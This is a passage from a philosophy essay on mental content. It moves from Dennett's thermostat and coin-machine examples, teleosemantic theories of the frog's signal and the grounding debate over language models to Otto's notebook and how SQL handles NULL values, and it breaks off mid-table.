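Dennett recommends McCarthy's paper and shares much of its outlook, but he is more interested in what happens when the thermostat gets more complicated. He also says more about how to take the intentional stance, his method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor first ascribes to the system belief in the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then adds the desires the system ought to have, which for people start with desires for things like survival, food and comfort. The predictor assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, and assumes less rationality where necessary. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool still rightly believes that he is in a bar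 and that the stool is close by.

Dennett illustrates the power of this method with a phone call. A woman learns that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone listening to her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. One of Dennett's Martians, using only physics, would have to calculate every movement on the way, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away.

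A thermostat has nothing like this. Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he objects that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it believes that the A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make the A more F. If someone connected the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed. Fodor's example of the war and chess game raises the same problem for a much more complex machine.

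Dennett's solution is to give the thermostat more connections to the world. He adds an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also adds some geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. The thermostat now also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping that keeps out draughts. Each internal state can now arise from other states in more ways and contribute to more conclusions. It also becomes much harder to find another job the device could do, such as controlling the speed of a train.

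Each addition therefore narrows what the thermostat's states could be about. Dennett thinks it eventually becomes practically impossible to interpret them in more than one way, though it remains possible in principle. Even a person's thoughts would fit a planet that differed from Earth only in some way too small for the person to detect. He concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into a system that really represents the world. Thermostats, household robots and people differ in degree, though enormously.

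Searle would not accept that the additions help. He imagines himself taking the place of the computer inside a robot with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and only follows rules. He concludes that the robot has no beliefs or other mental states about anything. McCarthy's reply to the original Chinese room also applies here. He argues that the process might understand something even if the man carrying it out does not. Neither argument settles whether the robot has beliefs, but Searle's does not affect Dennett's narrower point that more connections rule out more interpretations.

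It is less clear that this point rules out a "magic moment." Dennett shows that content can become more specific by degrees, but it doesn't follow that the simplest device already has a little belief. Similarly, one grain of sand is not a heap, even though no single added grain turns a few grains into a heap.

### Whether a useful belief is a real one

Some of Dennett's own examples suggest that a system can be usefully described as having beliefs without really having any. An electrician told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, which was a helpful way to think about protecting Dennett's water pump. He also advises people in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He declines to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that are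 merely handy to treat that way, because he thinks the task would be endless or arbitrary. But few people would accept that lightning has beliefs about the ground, however well the electrician's advice worked.

Usefulness also depends on who is using the idea. McCarthy imagines telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The child learns something from this, but a heating engineer does not. If usefulness decided whether the thermostat had a belief, it would have one for the child but not for the engineer. McCarthy invites this reading when he says that belief may usefully be ascribed only where it best expresses what someone knows. Dennett rejects it because, as he argued about the stockbroker, the pattern in the behaviour is there whoever is watching.

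In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agreed with Dennett, proposed a "unity condition" for this pattern. Beliefs and desires are legitimate explanations only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule covers everything it does, so there is no need to say that it wants food. Another animal might get food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells. If these episodes have nothing in common except that the animal does something likely to get it food, the explanation has to include food, and it makes sense to say that the animal wants food and thinks it can get some.

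Thermostats fail this test. A rule about the temperature at the sensor covers a hot room and a candle equally well, without reference to the room. McCarthy could correctly answer that his three beliefs describe thermostats with very different mechanisms, but "turns on the heat when the sensor is cold" describes them all too. Bennett accepts that his condition is a matter of degree, but adds that some things may not meet it at all. The simple thermostat can therefore have a place in Dennett's gradual series without having a belief.

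The improved thermostat does much better. It can detect a cold room from shivering people, a spoken complaint or a December date in Winnipeg, which have little else in common, and it can warm the room by means as different as burning fuel and blocking draughts. If the candle made its sensor register 30 degrees while the people in front of it were shivering, it could compare the two and conclude that the sensor was wrong.

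## A coin machine moved from the United States to Panama

The candle under the thermostat and the splash on the rain sensor cause mistakes only if the devices' states are about the room and the rain, rather than conditions at the sensor. This choice matters because we could hardly call a state true if it could never be false. Smoke usually goes with fire, but smoke from a smoke machine is not a false statement about fire. Egan quotes Dretske's view that a system has "something approximating meaning" only if it can get things wrong. A theory of content therefore has to explain misrepresentation, in which a state's content does not match the facts.

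In 1987, Dennett examined the problem using a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. He called it a "two-bitser", after "two bits", American slang for a quarter (25 cents). When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state that Dennett labels Q and accepts the coin. It responds to weight, thickness, diameter and material, so some worthless metal discs, called slugs, also put it into state Q. It also sometimes rejects a good quarter. It seems natural to say that Q means "there is a US quarter here" and that Q is false when a slug causes it.

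Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. A quarter-balboa is a slug in the United States, but in Panama it is the coin the machine is meant to accept, and the US quarter is the slug. The same physical state now seems to mean "there is a quarter-balboa here", although nobody has changed anything inside the machine.

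Dennett and the philosopher Ruth Millikan hold that when Q's meaning changes depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it would accept quarter-balboas, the first one it accepted was a success. If it arrived by accident, accepting the first one meant nothing, and Q came to be about quarter-balboas only when somebody noticed the machine was useful and kept it for that purpose. Dennett also imagines a counter inside the machine that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of American service. The counter is a physical trace of the machine's past, but it is hard to see why failing to reset it should affect what the next coin counts as.

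In some cases there may be no right answer about what Q means. Suppose the machine's owner in Panama never thinks about which coins it takes, and customers use both US quarters and quarter-balboas. Q could mean "quarter", "quarter-balboa" or "coin worth 25 cents", and examining the wiring would not show which. If nothing else settles it, then it is indeterminate, not just unknown, whether Q is true when a customer inserts a US quarter.

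### A frog that snaps at pellets

The intentions of a vending machine's owners can settle some of these questions, but a frog has no owners. Frogs have visual cells that respond strongly to small dark things moving past. In a pond these are mostly flies, and the frog catches them with its tongue. If someone tosses a lead pellet past the frog, it will catch and swallow that too. The signal from its eye is then false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "small dark moving thing", in which case the frog's mistake, if it made one, came later. Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by looking at causes and history, without assuming that anything already has a meaning.

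The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever it correlates with. Dretske gave a strict version in 1981. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, given certain background conditions, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state, is 1. Suppose people put 940 quarters, 10 slugs and 50 steel washers into the coin machine, which accepts the quarters and slugs but rejects the washers. When the machine is in state Q, the probability that it contains a quarter is 940/950, or about 98.9%, so Q does not carry the information that there is a quarter. It does carry the information that there is a quarter or a slug. But if that is what Q means, Q is still true when the machine contains a slug. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a claim of the form "this or that".

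Some theorists weaken the definition, requiring only that the state raise the probability of p, but this doesn't help much. Q raises the probability of a quarter from 94% to 98.9%, but it also raises the probability of a slug from 1% to 1.05%, which is the same proportional increase. The frog's signal likewise makes both flies and pellets more probable. *Demands on a representational theory* objects more broadly to such loose standards, because if every inner state that responds to a particular input represents that input, it becomes almost impossible even to imagine an account of the mind without representations.

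Dretske tried to allow for error by saying that a state acquires its content while the animal is learning. If only flies triggered the signal during that period, it would mean "fly", and a pellet that triggered it later would make it false. Fodor questioned whether there is a clear point at which learning ends. He also pointed out that this account gives no content to states that an animal has from birth. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate concepts or beliefs. A pellet would have triggered the signal during the learning period too, if anyone had thrown one, so it is unclear why the signal should mean "fly" just because nobody did.

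Millikan appeals to natural selection instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so the heart's function is to pump. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a signal whose function is to occur when food is present can also occur when food is absent, which makes misrepresentation possible. To work out what a signal means, Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought them something nutritious, so on her account the signal means roughly "food here", and it is false when the pellet triggers it.

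Karen Neander also appeals to selection, but she considers what the visual system evolved to respond to and reaches a different answer. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, she holds that evolution favoured toads whose perceptual states responded to small, dark, moving objects, because those toads were better at hunting flies, and that the states therefore represent such objects. On this view, the signal is not false when a pellet triggers it, but it would be false if a damaged nerve produced it when nothing small and dark was moving.

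Fodor objected that selection cannot decide between the descriptions "fly", "food" and "small dark thing". If nearly every small dark thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, and flies were food, then frogs that caught one caught all three, and did equally well however anyone described the catch. Millikan can answer that the catch was useful because it was nutritious, which is a good reason to prefer "food" to "fly". But Neander can answer that the catch set off the signal because it was small and dark. Millikan seems to be explaining why the signal was worth having, and Neander how the eye produces it. If so, the frog's signal does not need one content that serves both explanations.

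Fodor wanted to explain error without relying on evolution. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein use, a cleverly painted mule makes someone think "zebra". It can do this only because zebras make the person think "zebra". If the person learned to spot the paint, mules would stop having this effect but zebras would not. The link with mules depends on the link with zebras, but not the other way round, so the thought is about zebras and is wrong about the mule. Philosophers call his theory asymmetric dependence.

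Fodor's theory favours "small dark moving thing" as the meaning of the frog's signal, because flies set off the signal only by being small, dark and moving, while pellets would still set it off if every fly turned white. The theory doesn't favour either quarters or quarter-balboas as the meaning of Q in the coin machine, because both coins trigger Q through the same properties and neither link depends on the other. Fodor didn't intend the theory for vending machines, but Dennett thought it had the same problem with people. He asked how Fodor could establish that his own word "horse" meant horse, and not "horse or anything four-legged that looks like one", without trusting introspection or appealing to function after all.

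Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts with what a system reliably achieves. Evolution, learning or the system's own survival may have stabilised this result, meaning that producing it in the past helps explain why the system still produces it. Shea calls such results task functions, and he also includes results of deliberate design. He then asks which relations between the system's inner states and the world explain its success. These relations are "exploitable", meaning that the system can use them. They include correlations, such as that between the frog's signal and flies, and structural correspondences, such as that between a map and a town.

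If the frog's stabilised result is getting fed, the signal's correlation with food explains the frog's success better than its correlation with small dark things does, because inedible small dark things are no use to a frog. The signal is therefore false when a pellet triggers it. But "fly" and "edible flying thing" might explain the success about equally well, and the theory does not settle which is the content. In Panama, the content of Q would change as the owner came to keep and refill the machine because it took quarter-balboas, and the change need not happen at any particular coin. *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (Mace 2025) places Shea with Egan among those who avoid the old puzzles by being pragmatic or antirealist about content while treating its vehicles as real. That describes Egan better than Shea, who holds that a system's history and its relations to the world largely determine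 what its states are about.

Noam Chomsky thinks the whole dispute is misguided. According to Egan, he says there is no meaningful question about whether the frog represents a fly or a moving dot, because content plays no part in the scientific theory of its vision. Egan replies that scientists need some notion of content to describe the ability they set out to explain, such as seeing what is where. Her reply leaves Chomsky partly right about the frog, because a scientist can trace the signal from eye to tongue without deciding whether it means "fly". But the scientist needs some description of what the signal means to say when the frog has made a mistake.

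### Whether human content is borrowed too

Dennett once suggested the coin machine to Fodor as a simple case of misrepresentation. Fodor immediately called it irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that artifacts have only derived content. An encyclopedia, for example, contains information about thousands of things only because people wrote it and can read it, and putting it into a computer that answers questions would not change this. Searle holds that the same is true of any state in a machine, whereas human beliefs have content of their own, which philosophers call original or intrinsic.

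Most people who reject this contrast argue that the content of some computer states is not derived. Nanay (2006) notes that Dennett, rather surprisingly, argued instead that human content is derived too. In his example, someone who wants to see the 25th century arranges to sleep in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule for four hundred years, they build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots. The robot makes its own plans, some of which its owner would have hated. If all artifacts have only derived content, the robot's plans and perceptions have only the content they derive from its job of protecting the sleeper.

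Dennett then points out that people are in much the same position. Richard Dawkins had described animals as "survival machines" that evolution built to preserve their genes. If the robot's content is derived because something else gave it its purpose, then so is ours, although genes have no thoughts from which our content could derive. Natural selection has no intentions either, but it can favour a design for a reason that nothing has represented, as when it favours a heart because it pumps blood.

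This argument weakens the idea that being made for a purpose rules out having content of one's own. It also supports Dennett's more disturbing conclusion that human thoughts can be as indeterminate as Q. It doesn't show that human content is derived in the ordinary sense, because nobody has to interpret a frog or a person for selection to have given them functions.

Dennett illustrates this with a man called Jones, who thinks he sees a horse. Someone then takes him to another planet, where he looks at a "schmorse", an animal that only a trained biologist could distinguish from a horse. Searle and Fodor think there is a fact about whether Jones now wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks there may not be. In another case, a tribe says "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When a visitor shows them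 acetylene, a different gas of the same broad chemical family, they call it glug too. Nothing they have said or done decides whether this is a mistake. Many people will find Dennett more convincing about glug than about Jones, because Jones seems to know what he means by "horse", although his feeling of knowing would be the same on either planet.

### What learning might add

Dretske agreed with Searle that computers lacked something essential, but he thought a machine could acquire it. When Dennett asked him about the robot, he replied that an artifact could come to have original content, but only after it had a chance to learn.

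His reason was a worry that content might have no effect in the brain, where cells respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to what those signals mean. In the same way, when a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she sings has nothing to do with the breaking. Dretske's solution was learning. Suppose a bird eats a poisonous butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies with the same markings. A state in its brain that indicates those markings now makes it turn away. The state gained this control because of what it indicated, so what it indicated helps explain why the bird turns away.

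The thermostat fails this standard. Its metal strip controls the heating because it bends with the temperature, but an engineer noticed the bending and connected the strip to the heating. The frog also fails if evolution wired its eye to its tongue before it hatched. Dennett objected that if learning can give a state content during an animal's life, selection should be able to do so over the history of its species. He seems right about content, but less clearly right about explanation. The success of a frog's ancestors explains why there are frogs with this wiring, but perhaps not why a particular frog's signal moves its tongue.

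Training a neural network resembles the bird's learning more than the engineer's wiring. An algorithm changes each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the correct next token more probable. Suppose one pattern of activity tends to occur when a passage describes wet weather. If the network predicts "umbrella" better when that pattern has more influence, training increases its influence. The pattern comes to affect the output because of what it indicates, even if no engineer has noticed it. Unlike evolution, the algorithm does not try random changes, but Goldstein and Levinstein reasonably think this does not affect whether training can create functions.

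Fodor's joke about the whistle has an answer here, because the weights normally stay fixed once training is over. But unlike the bird, which got sick, the network is not harmed when it makes a poor prediction, and people decide what counts as a good one. Someone who thinks that functions must serve a system's own needs could therefore say that training gives the network only functions that serve its makers. Dretske's condition seems weaker, because he allowed that learning could give the robot's states original content even though its makers chose its goal. If so, a trained network can probably meet the condition, but it remains open whether the pattern indicates wet weather or only text about wet weather.

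### Models that have only read about rain

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this doubt in 1990, when he asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the equivalent problem for language models, which turn text into vectors, or lists of numbers. The problem is how any of a model's vectors could be about rain, for example, if the model has only ever received text.

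Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph, and a superintelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both people itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this because language models give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the islanders may never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to have only the meaning that the islanders read into them.

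Giving the octopus eyes may not be enough for referential grounding, which is Coelho Mollo and Millière's term for the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs, but it would still be learning from data that other creatures gathered. Linking words to images, definitions, a database or a conversation partner's ideas connects one representation with another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-only model might have referential grounding and that a model with a camera might lack it.

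Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that to represent something in the world, a state must carry information about it and must have persisted because carrying that information was useful. In a 2026 post about the finished paper, they argue that text meets the first condition indirectly, since the people who wrote about rain had mostly been out in it. People also rely on long causal chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. For the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, which can reward a chatbot for accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. States that help the model answer correctly persist because they carry information about the world, and they misrepresent it when they lead the model to answer as if the world were different.

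This argument faces the same problem as the frog example. Training compares answers with the world only indirectly, usually through human or automated ratings or reference answers, which may be wrong. A state that helps a model answer questions about the weather might therefore have the function of tracking the weather, what people believe about it, or what raters will accept. When all three agree, training rewards tracking any of them equally. If raters are reliable, Millikan could say that the answers are useful because they are accurate. If raters share a false belief, training would favour answers that match it, and it is hard to say whether the resulting state misrepresents the weather or correctly represents what people think.

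Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough on its own in restricted domains such as board games. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it. This is good evidence that the network used a state that tracked the board, not just one that outsiders could decode. But the experiment supports a claim about rain only indirectly, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the position,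 while a text about the weather does not determine the weather.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 post, asked how such states differ from those of an ordinary automatic controller, which engineers also adjust until it works well. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this comparison, because they do not claim that a state with content is a belief or that a system with such states understands anything. They also think a model's states might have "alien" contents that match no human concept. "Rain" might then be only the nearest English word for what a model's state represents, as "fly" may be for what the frog's state represents.

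Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the grounding objection that cats are causally connected to a model's states, because cats cause text about cats and that text affects the model. They add that a representation doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. A falling barometer can represent a coming storm that did not cause the reading, since low pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable model could form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, much as scientists infer things they cannot see. Finally, they note that the objection would apply only to models limited to text, and many now also process images. The suggestion about hypotheses is the most interesting, because the best explanation of a weather report is sometimes that its writer was wrong, which would give the model a reason to distinguish rain from talk of rain.

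*Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. If grounding depends on history, then in one sense they could, because history explains how a model's weights came to work so well but not what they do now. A computer that acquired the same weights by accident would produce the same answers, just as a machine built for Panama would accept the same coins as one shipped from the United States.

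### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a much more negative conclusion, that what language models produce has no literal meaning. Their first premise is that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. They imagine a woman called Sita who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means the baseball bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Their second premise is that language models cannot have such intentions. They argue that people who find a model's answer meaningful are treating it like a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand, and they call this "ersatz"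 meaning.

Many philosophers would reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, for example, argue that a word can get its reference from the community that uses it. Someone who has read only the false claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic still refers to Peano when repeating it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. They borrow Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he uses the name for his pet, he is not referring to the emperor.

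The second premise is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by claiming that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the model's first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then updates the vector for each token at every layer, using information from the tokens before it. "Bat" can end up with very different vectors after "out of the cave flew a" and after "the batter swung his". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also do not require Sita to think consciously about her intention. They describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what someone says. If a model has an internal state that represents the animal, and that state leads it to write "bat", the model has something very similar to an implicit intention.

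They also argue that because training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, any beliefs it had would be about tokens. But evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, and most of an animal's perceptions are about other things, such as food. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a good way for a model to predict what people write about it. And even if a model's outputs were meaningless, the internal states that produce them might not be. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing the language. It is debatable whether the sounds mean anything when this person makes them, but the person certainly has beliefs.

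A better argument in the same paper uses an imaginary language, English*, with the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If speakers of English* had produced text with exactly the same statistical patterns as English text, training on it would plausibly have given a model the same weights and outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this to deny that models are sensitive to whether their outputs can be understood. The argument does show, like Fodor's war and chess game, that nothing inside the model determines what its states are about. But nothing inside the coin machine determined what Q meant either, and on Millikan's theory Q still meant one thing in the United States and came to mean another in Panama. The states of two identical models could also differ in meaning if one model learned from people writing about rain and the other from people using the same sentences to write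 about something else.

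## A database record with an empty field

The meaning of a database record is usually clear because people settled it when they designed the database. If a clinic stores "O" in the field "blood_type" of a patient called Carl, the record is about Carl's blood, and it is wrong if his blood is type A. Its content is plainly derived. But the record has no sensor to update it and no awning to control. It stays on a disk until somebody looks it up, which makes it seem a worse candidate for belief than the thermostat. On one well-known view, however, even such a passive record can be part of a belief if someone relies on it in the right way.

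### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine a woman called Inga who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She already had this standing belief before she recalled it, like Kai's belief about garden snails. Otto hears about the same exhibition. He has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that this belief was partly in the notebook.

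Many people would rather say that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, and came to believe the address when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this explanation takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address and then consulted it. If Otto uses his notebook as automatically as she uses her memory, the extra belief is just as unnecessary. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he believes the museum is there, although the inside of his head is the same as Otto's.

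They list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information from it without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are less sure about the fourth, since people might acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception without ever consciously endorsing them.

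Whether Carl's blood type meets these conditions depends on who is using the record. Before a transfusion, hospital staff normally retest the patient's blood rather than trust an old entry, so they don't automatically endorse it. But Carl might have typed "O" into a file on his phone after a test, and might copy it onto every form that requires his blood type. Clark and Chalmers say that some computer files may qualify, though in intermediate cases it may be indeterminate whether the person has the belief. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark adds that a book in his home library would not qualify. Google on a phone would not qualify either, because people do not automatically endorse what they find there.

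### Phone numbers and a pencil

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out that the first three conditions count too many things as beliefs. Otto can easily call directory assistance, and he accepts whatever number the operator gives him. If that were enough, he would already have a correct belief about the phone number of every listed person. The fourth condition excludes these numbers because Otto never endorsed them. But conscious endorsement happens inside Otto's head, so this condition gives the head a special status that Clark and Chalmers wanted to deny it. Rupert thinks it is then simpler to say that Otto uses the notebook as a tool. Requiring only that the person caused the entry to exist would not help either, since someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke.

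Clark and Chalmers could reply that how a person acquires a belief does not determine where the belief is located afterwards. People learn many things by reading, but nobody concludes that those beliefs are in their eyes. This reply keeps their view consistent, but it does not show that the notebook is better described as part of Otto's mind than as a tool.

Rupert also appeals to experiments on memory. If people learn that John is married to Sally, and then that he has divorced her and married Mary, the old pairing makes the new one harder to learn. Someone who writes the new pairing in a notebook doesn't have this difficulty. People also remember a pair of words like "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence to connect them. In a notebook, the pair is equally easy to find whoever made up the sentence. Rupert concludes that notebooks and human memory are different kinds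 of thing, and that psychologists would gain little by grouping them together. Clark replies that the processes inside the head may differ from one another just as much. Rupert's evidence is stronger against a single science of memory than against Otto's belief. A woman who never confused Sally with Mary would have an unusual memory, but she could still believe that John was married to Mary.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa attacked the view in *The bounds of cognition* (2001). Their later paper, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, opens with a joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a thinker's mind from its close connection to the thinker. A nerve can make a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. *Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams and Maher,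 denies that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. They seem right about Otto. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind because its entries do what stored memories do, not because he carries it around. Nothing in the pencil plays that role.

Adams and Aizawa also object that a process is cognitive only if it involves content that does not derive from convention, and ink on paper means something only by convention. Clark responds by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they later inspect and interpret. Few people would deny that these pictures were part of the Martians' memory. Adams and Aizawa also allow that some parts of a cognitive process may lack such content. This helps Clark, because reading the notebook gives Otto thoughts that have it, but only while he reads. While the notebook is closed, its entry still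 has only conventional meaning, whereas Inga's memory presumably has content of its own even when she is asleep. Clark admits that this is a harder question.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the believer is Otto, or, as they prefer to say, a larger system made up of Otto and his notebook, and not the notebook itself. The part of Inga's brain that stores the address is likewise not a believer. Suppose Carl's sister can also open the file on his phone, but thinks the laboratory made a mistake. The entry "O" may be part of Carl's belief about his blood type, but not part of any such belief of hers. Since the entry is the same, the difference must lie in how each person uses it.

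A database can do more than a notebook. A query can match Carl's blood type against a list of donors and print the names of those who match. But someone wrote the query for that purpose, just as someone wrote the awning controller's rule about wind. A program that used the records to order blood, detected conflicts between them and requested new tests would be a better candidate for belief. The candidate would then be the whole system, of which the record is only a part.

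### A query that leaves Carl out

If Otto had never written the museum's address in his notebook, he would find nothing there and have no belief about where the museum was. A database needs an explicit rule for blanks, because programs compare them with other values and count them. In the 1970s Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database, proposed a special marker for missing values. This marker became known as NULL, and it is different from the number 0 and from empty text. In SQL, the language most people use to query databases, comparing anything with NULL gives a third truth value, unknown.

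SQL combines the three values according to tables that the logician Stephen Kleene devised for calculations that might never produce an answer. The idea is to give a definite result only when it would be the same whether the unknown part turned out true or false. "Unknown OR true" is therefore true, and "unknown AND false" is false. NOT unknown is unknown. The other combinations that include an unknown follow the same idea:

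| P | Q | P AND Q | P OR Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | true | unknown | true |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Now suppose the clinic has three patients: Ali, who is 25, Bea, who is 40, and Carl, whose age is NULL. Someone asks for every patient who satisfies the condition "age = 40 OR NOT (age = 40)":

| Patient | age | age = 40 | NOT (age = 40) | The whole condition |
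|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 25 | false | true | true |
| Bea | 40 | true | false | true |
| Carl | NULL | unknown | unknown | unknown |

SQL returns only the rows for which the condition evaluates as true, so it returns Ali and Bea. Carl's actual age must also be either 40 or not 40, so the condition is true of him, but the query leaves him out. Even the condition "age = age" excludes him, because SQL does not treat NULL as equal to NULL.

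*Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2020) explains that SQL uses the third value only while evaluating the condition, then discards unknown rows along with false ones. The paper shows that a version of SQL with only true and false could express all the same queries if it counted any comparison with NULL as false from the start. In that version, "age = 40" is false for Carl, so "NOT (age = 40)" is true and the query finds him. But a query for patients who are not 40 would also find him, although he might be 40.

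### Checking every possible age

Supervaluation, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1960s, gives the right answer about Carl. Under this method, a claim is true if it is true on every way of filling in what is missing, false if it is false on every way, and otherwise has no truth value. Suppose Carl's age is a whole number from 0 to 120. "Age = 40" is true for one of these 121 ages and false for the other 120, so it has no truth value. "NOT (age = 40)" is true for 120 and false for one, so it has none either. But "age = 40 OR NOT (age = 40)" is true for all 121, so it is true.

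No truth table could produce this result. The condition "age = 40 OR age = 41" is true on two possibilities and false on 119, so it has no truth value. In both this condition and the earlier one, neither of the claims joined by OR has a truth value. A table that uses only the truth values of the parts must therefore give both conditions the same result, although the earlier one is certainly true of Carl and this one might be false. Kleene's table gives unknown for both, which is correct only for "age = 40 OR age = 41".

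Database researchers have a similar idea called certain answers, which are the answers a query returns on every possible completion of the database (*Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, 2014). SQL often returns different answers. According to *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020), earlier research found that SQL can miss answers that are certain and return answers that are not.

The second kind of mistake may be more dangerous. Suppose a blood bank has a list of donors and a separate list of infected donors, and the only entry on the infected list has NULL where the donor's number should be. Someone asks for all donors who have no matching entry on the infected list. For each donor, SQL compares the donor's number with NULL, gets unknown, and discards the entry as if it did not match. The query returns every donor, including the infected one. Libkin and Peterfreund point out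 that another way of writing such a query, which textbooks treat as equivalent, is not equivalent when there are NULLs. In this example, the other version returns no donors.

Checking every completion would prevent both mistakes, but it quickly becomes impractical. Three patients with missing ages give 121 × 121 × 121, or about 1.8 million, possibilities. Shortcuts exist for only some queries.

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter traced the trouble with NULL to a mistaken idea of what a database is. Designers had treated a database as a logician's model, a situation in which every claim is either true or false. To handle empty fields, they had to add a third truth value and look for truth tables that made sense of it, typically without success. Reiter preferred to treat a database as a list of statements and ask what follows from them. The clinic's list would imply that Carl has an age,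 but not which age. It would imply that he is either 40 or not 40, without implying either one. "Unknown" then means that the list leaves a claim about Carl open, not that the claim has a third truth value.

### Five ways for a value to be missing

Reiter's approach suits a missing age, but fields can be empty for other reasons. Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, complains that there is only one NULL and asks how many reasons there can be for something to be missing. Codd himself later proposed separate marks for values that are missing but applicable and values that are inapplicable, along with a four-valued logic to handle them. At least five situations are worth separating:

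| Situation | Example | Where the gap is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | The clinic has no field for allergies | In the system's information |
| Value unknown | Carl has an age, but nobody entered it | In the system's information |
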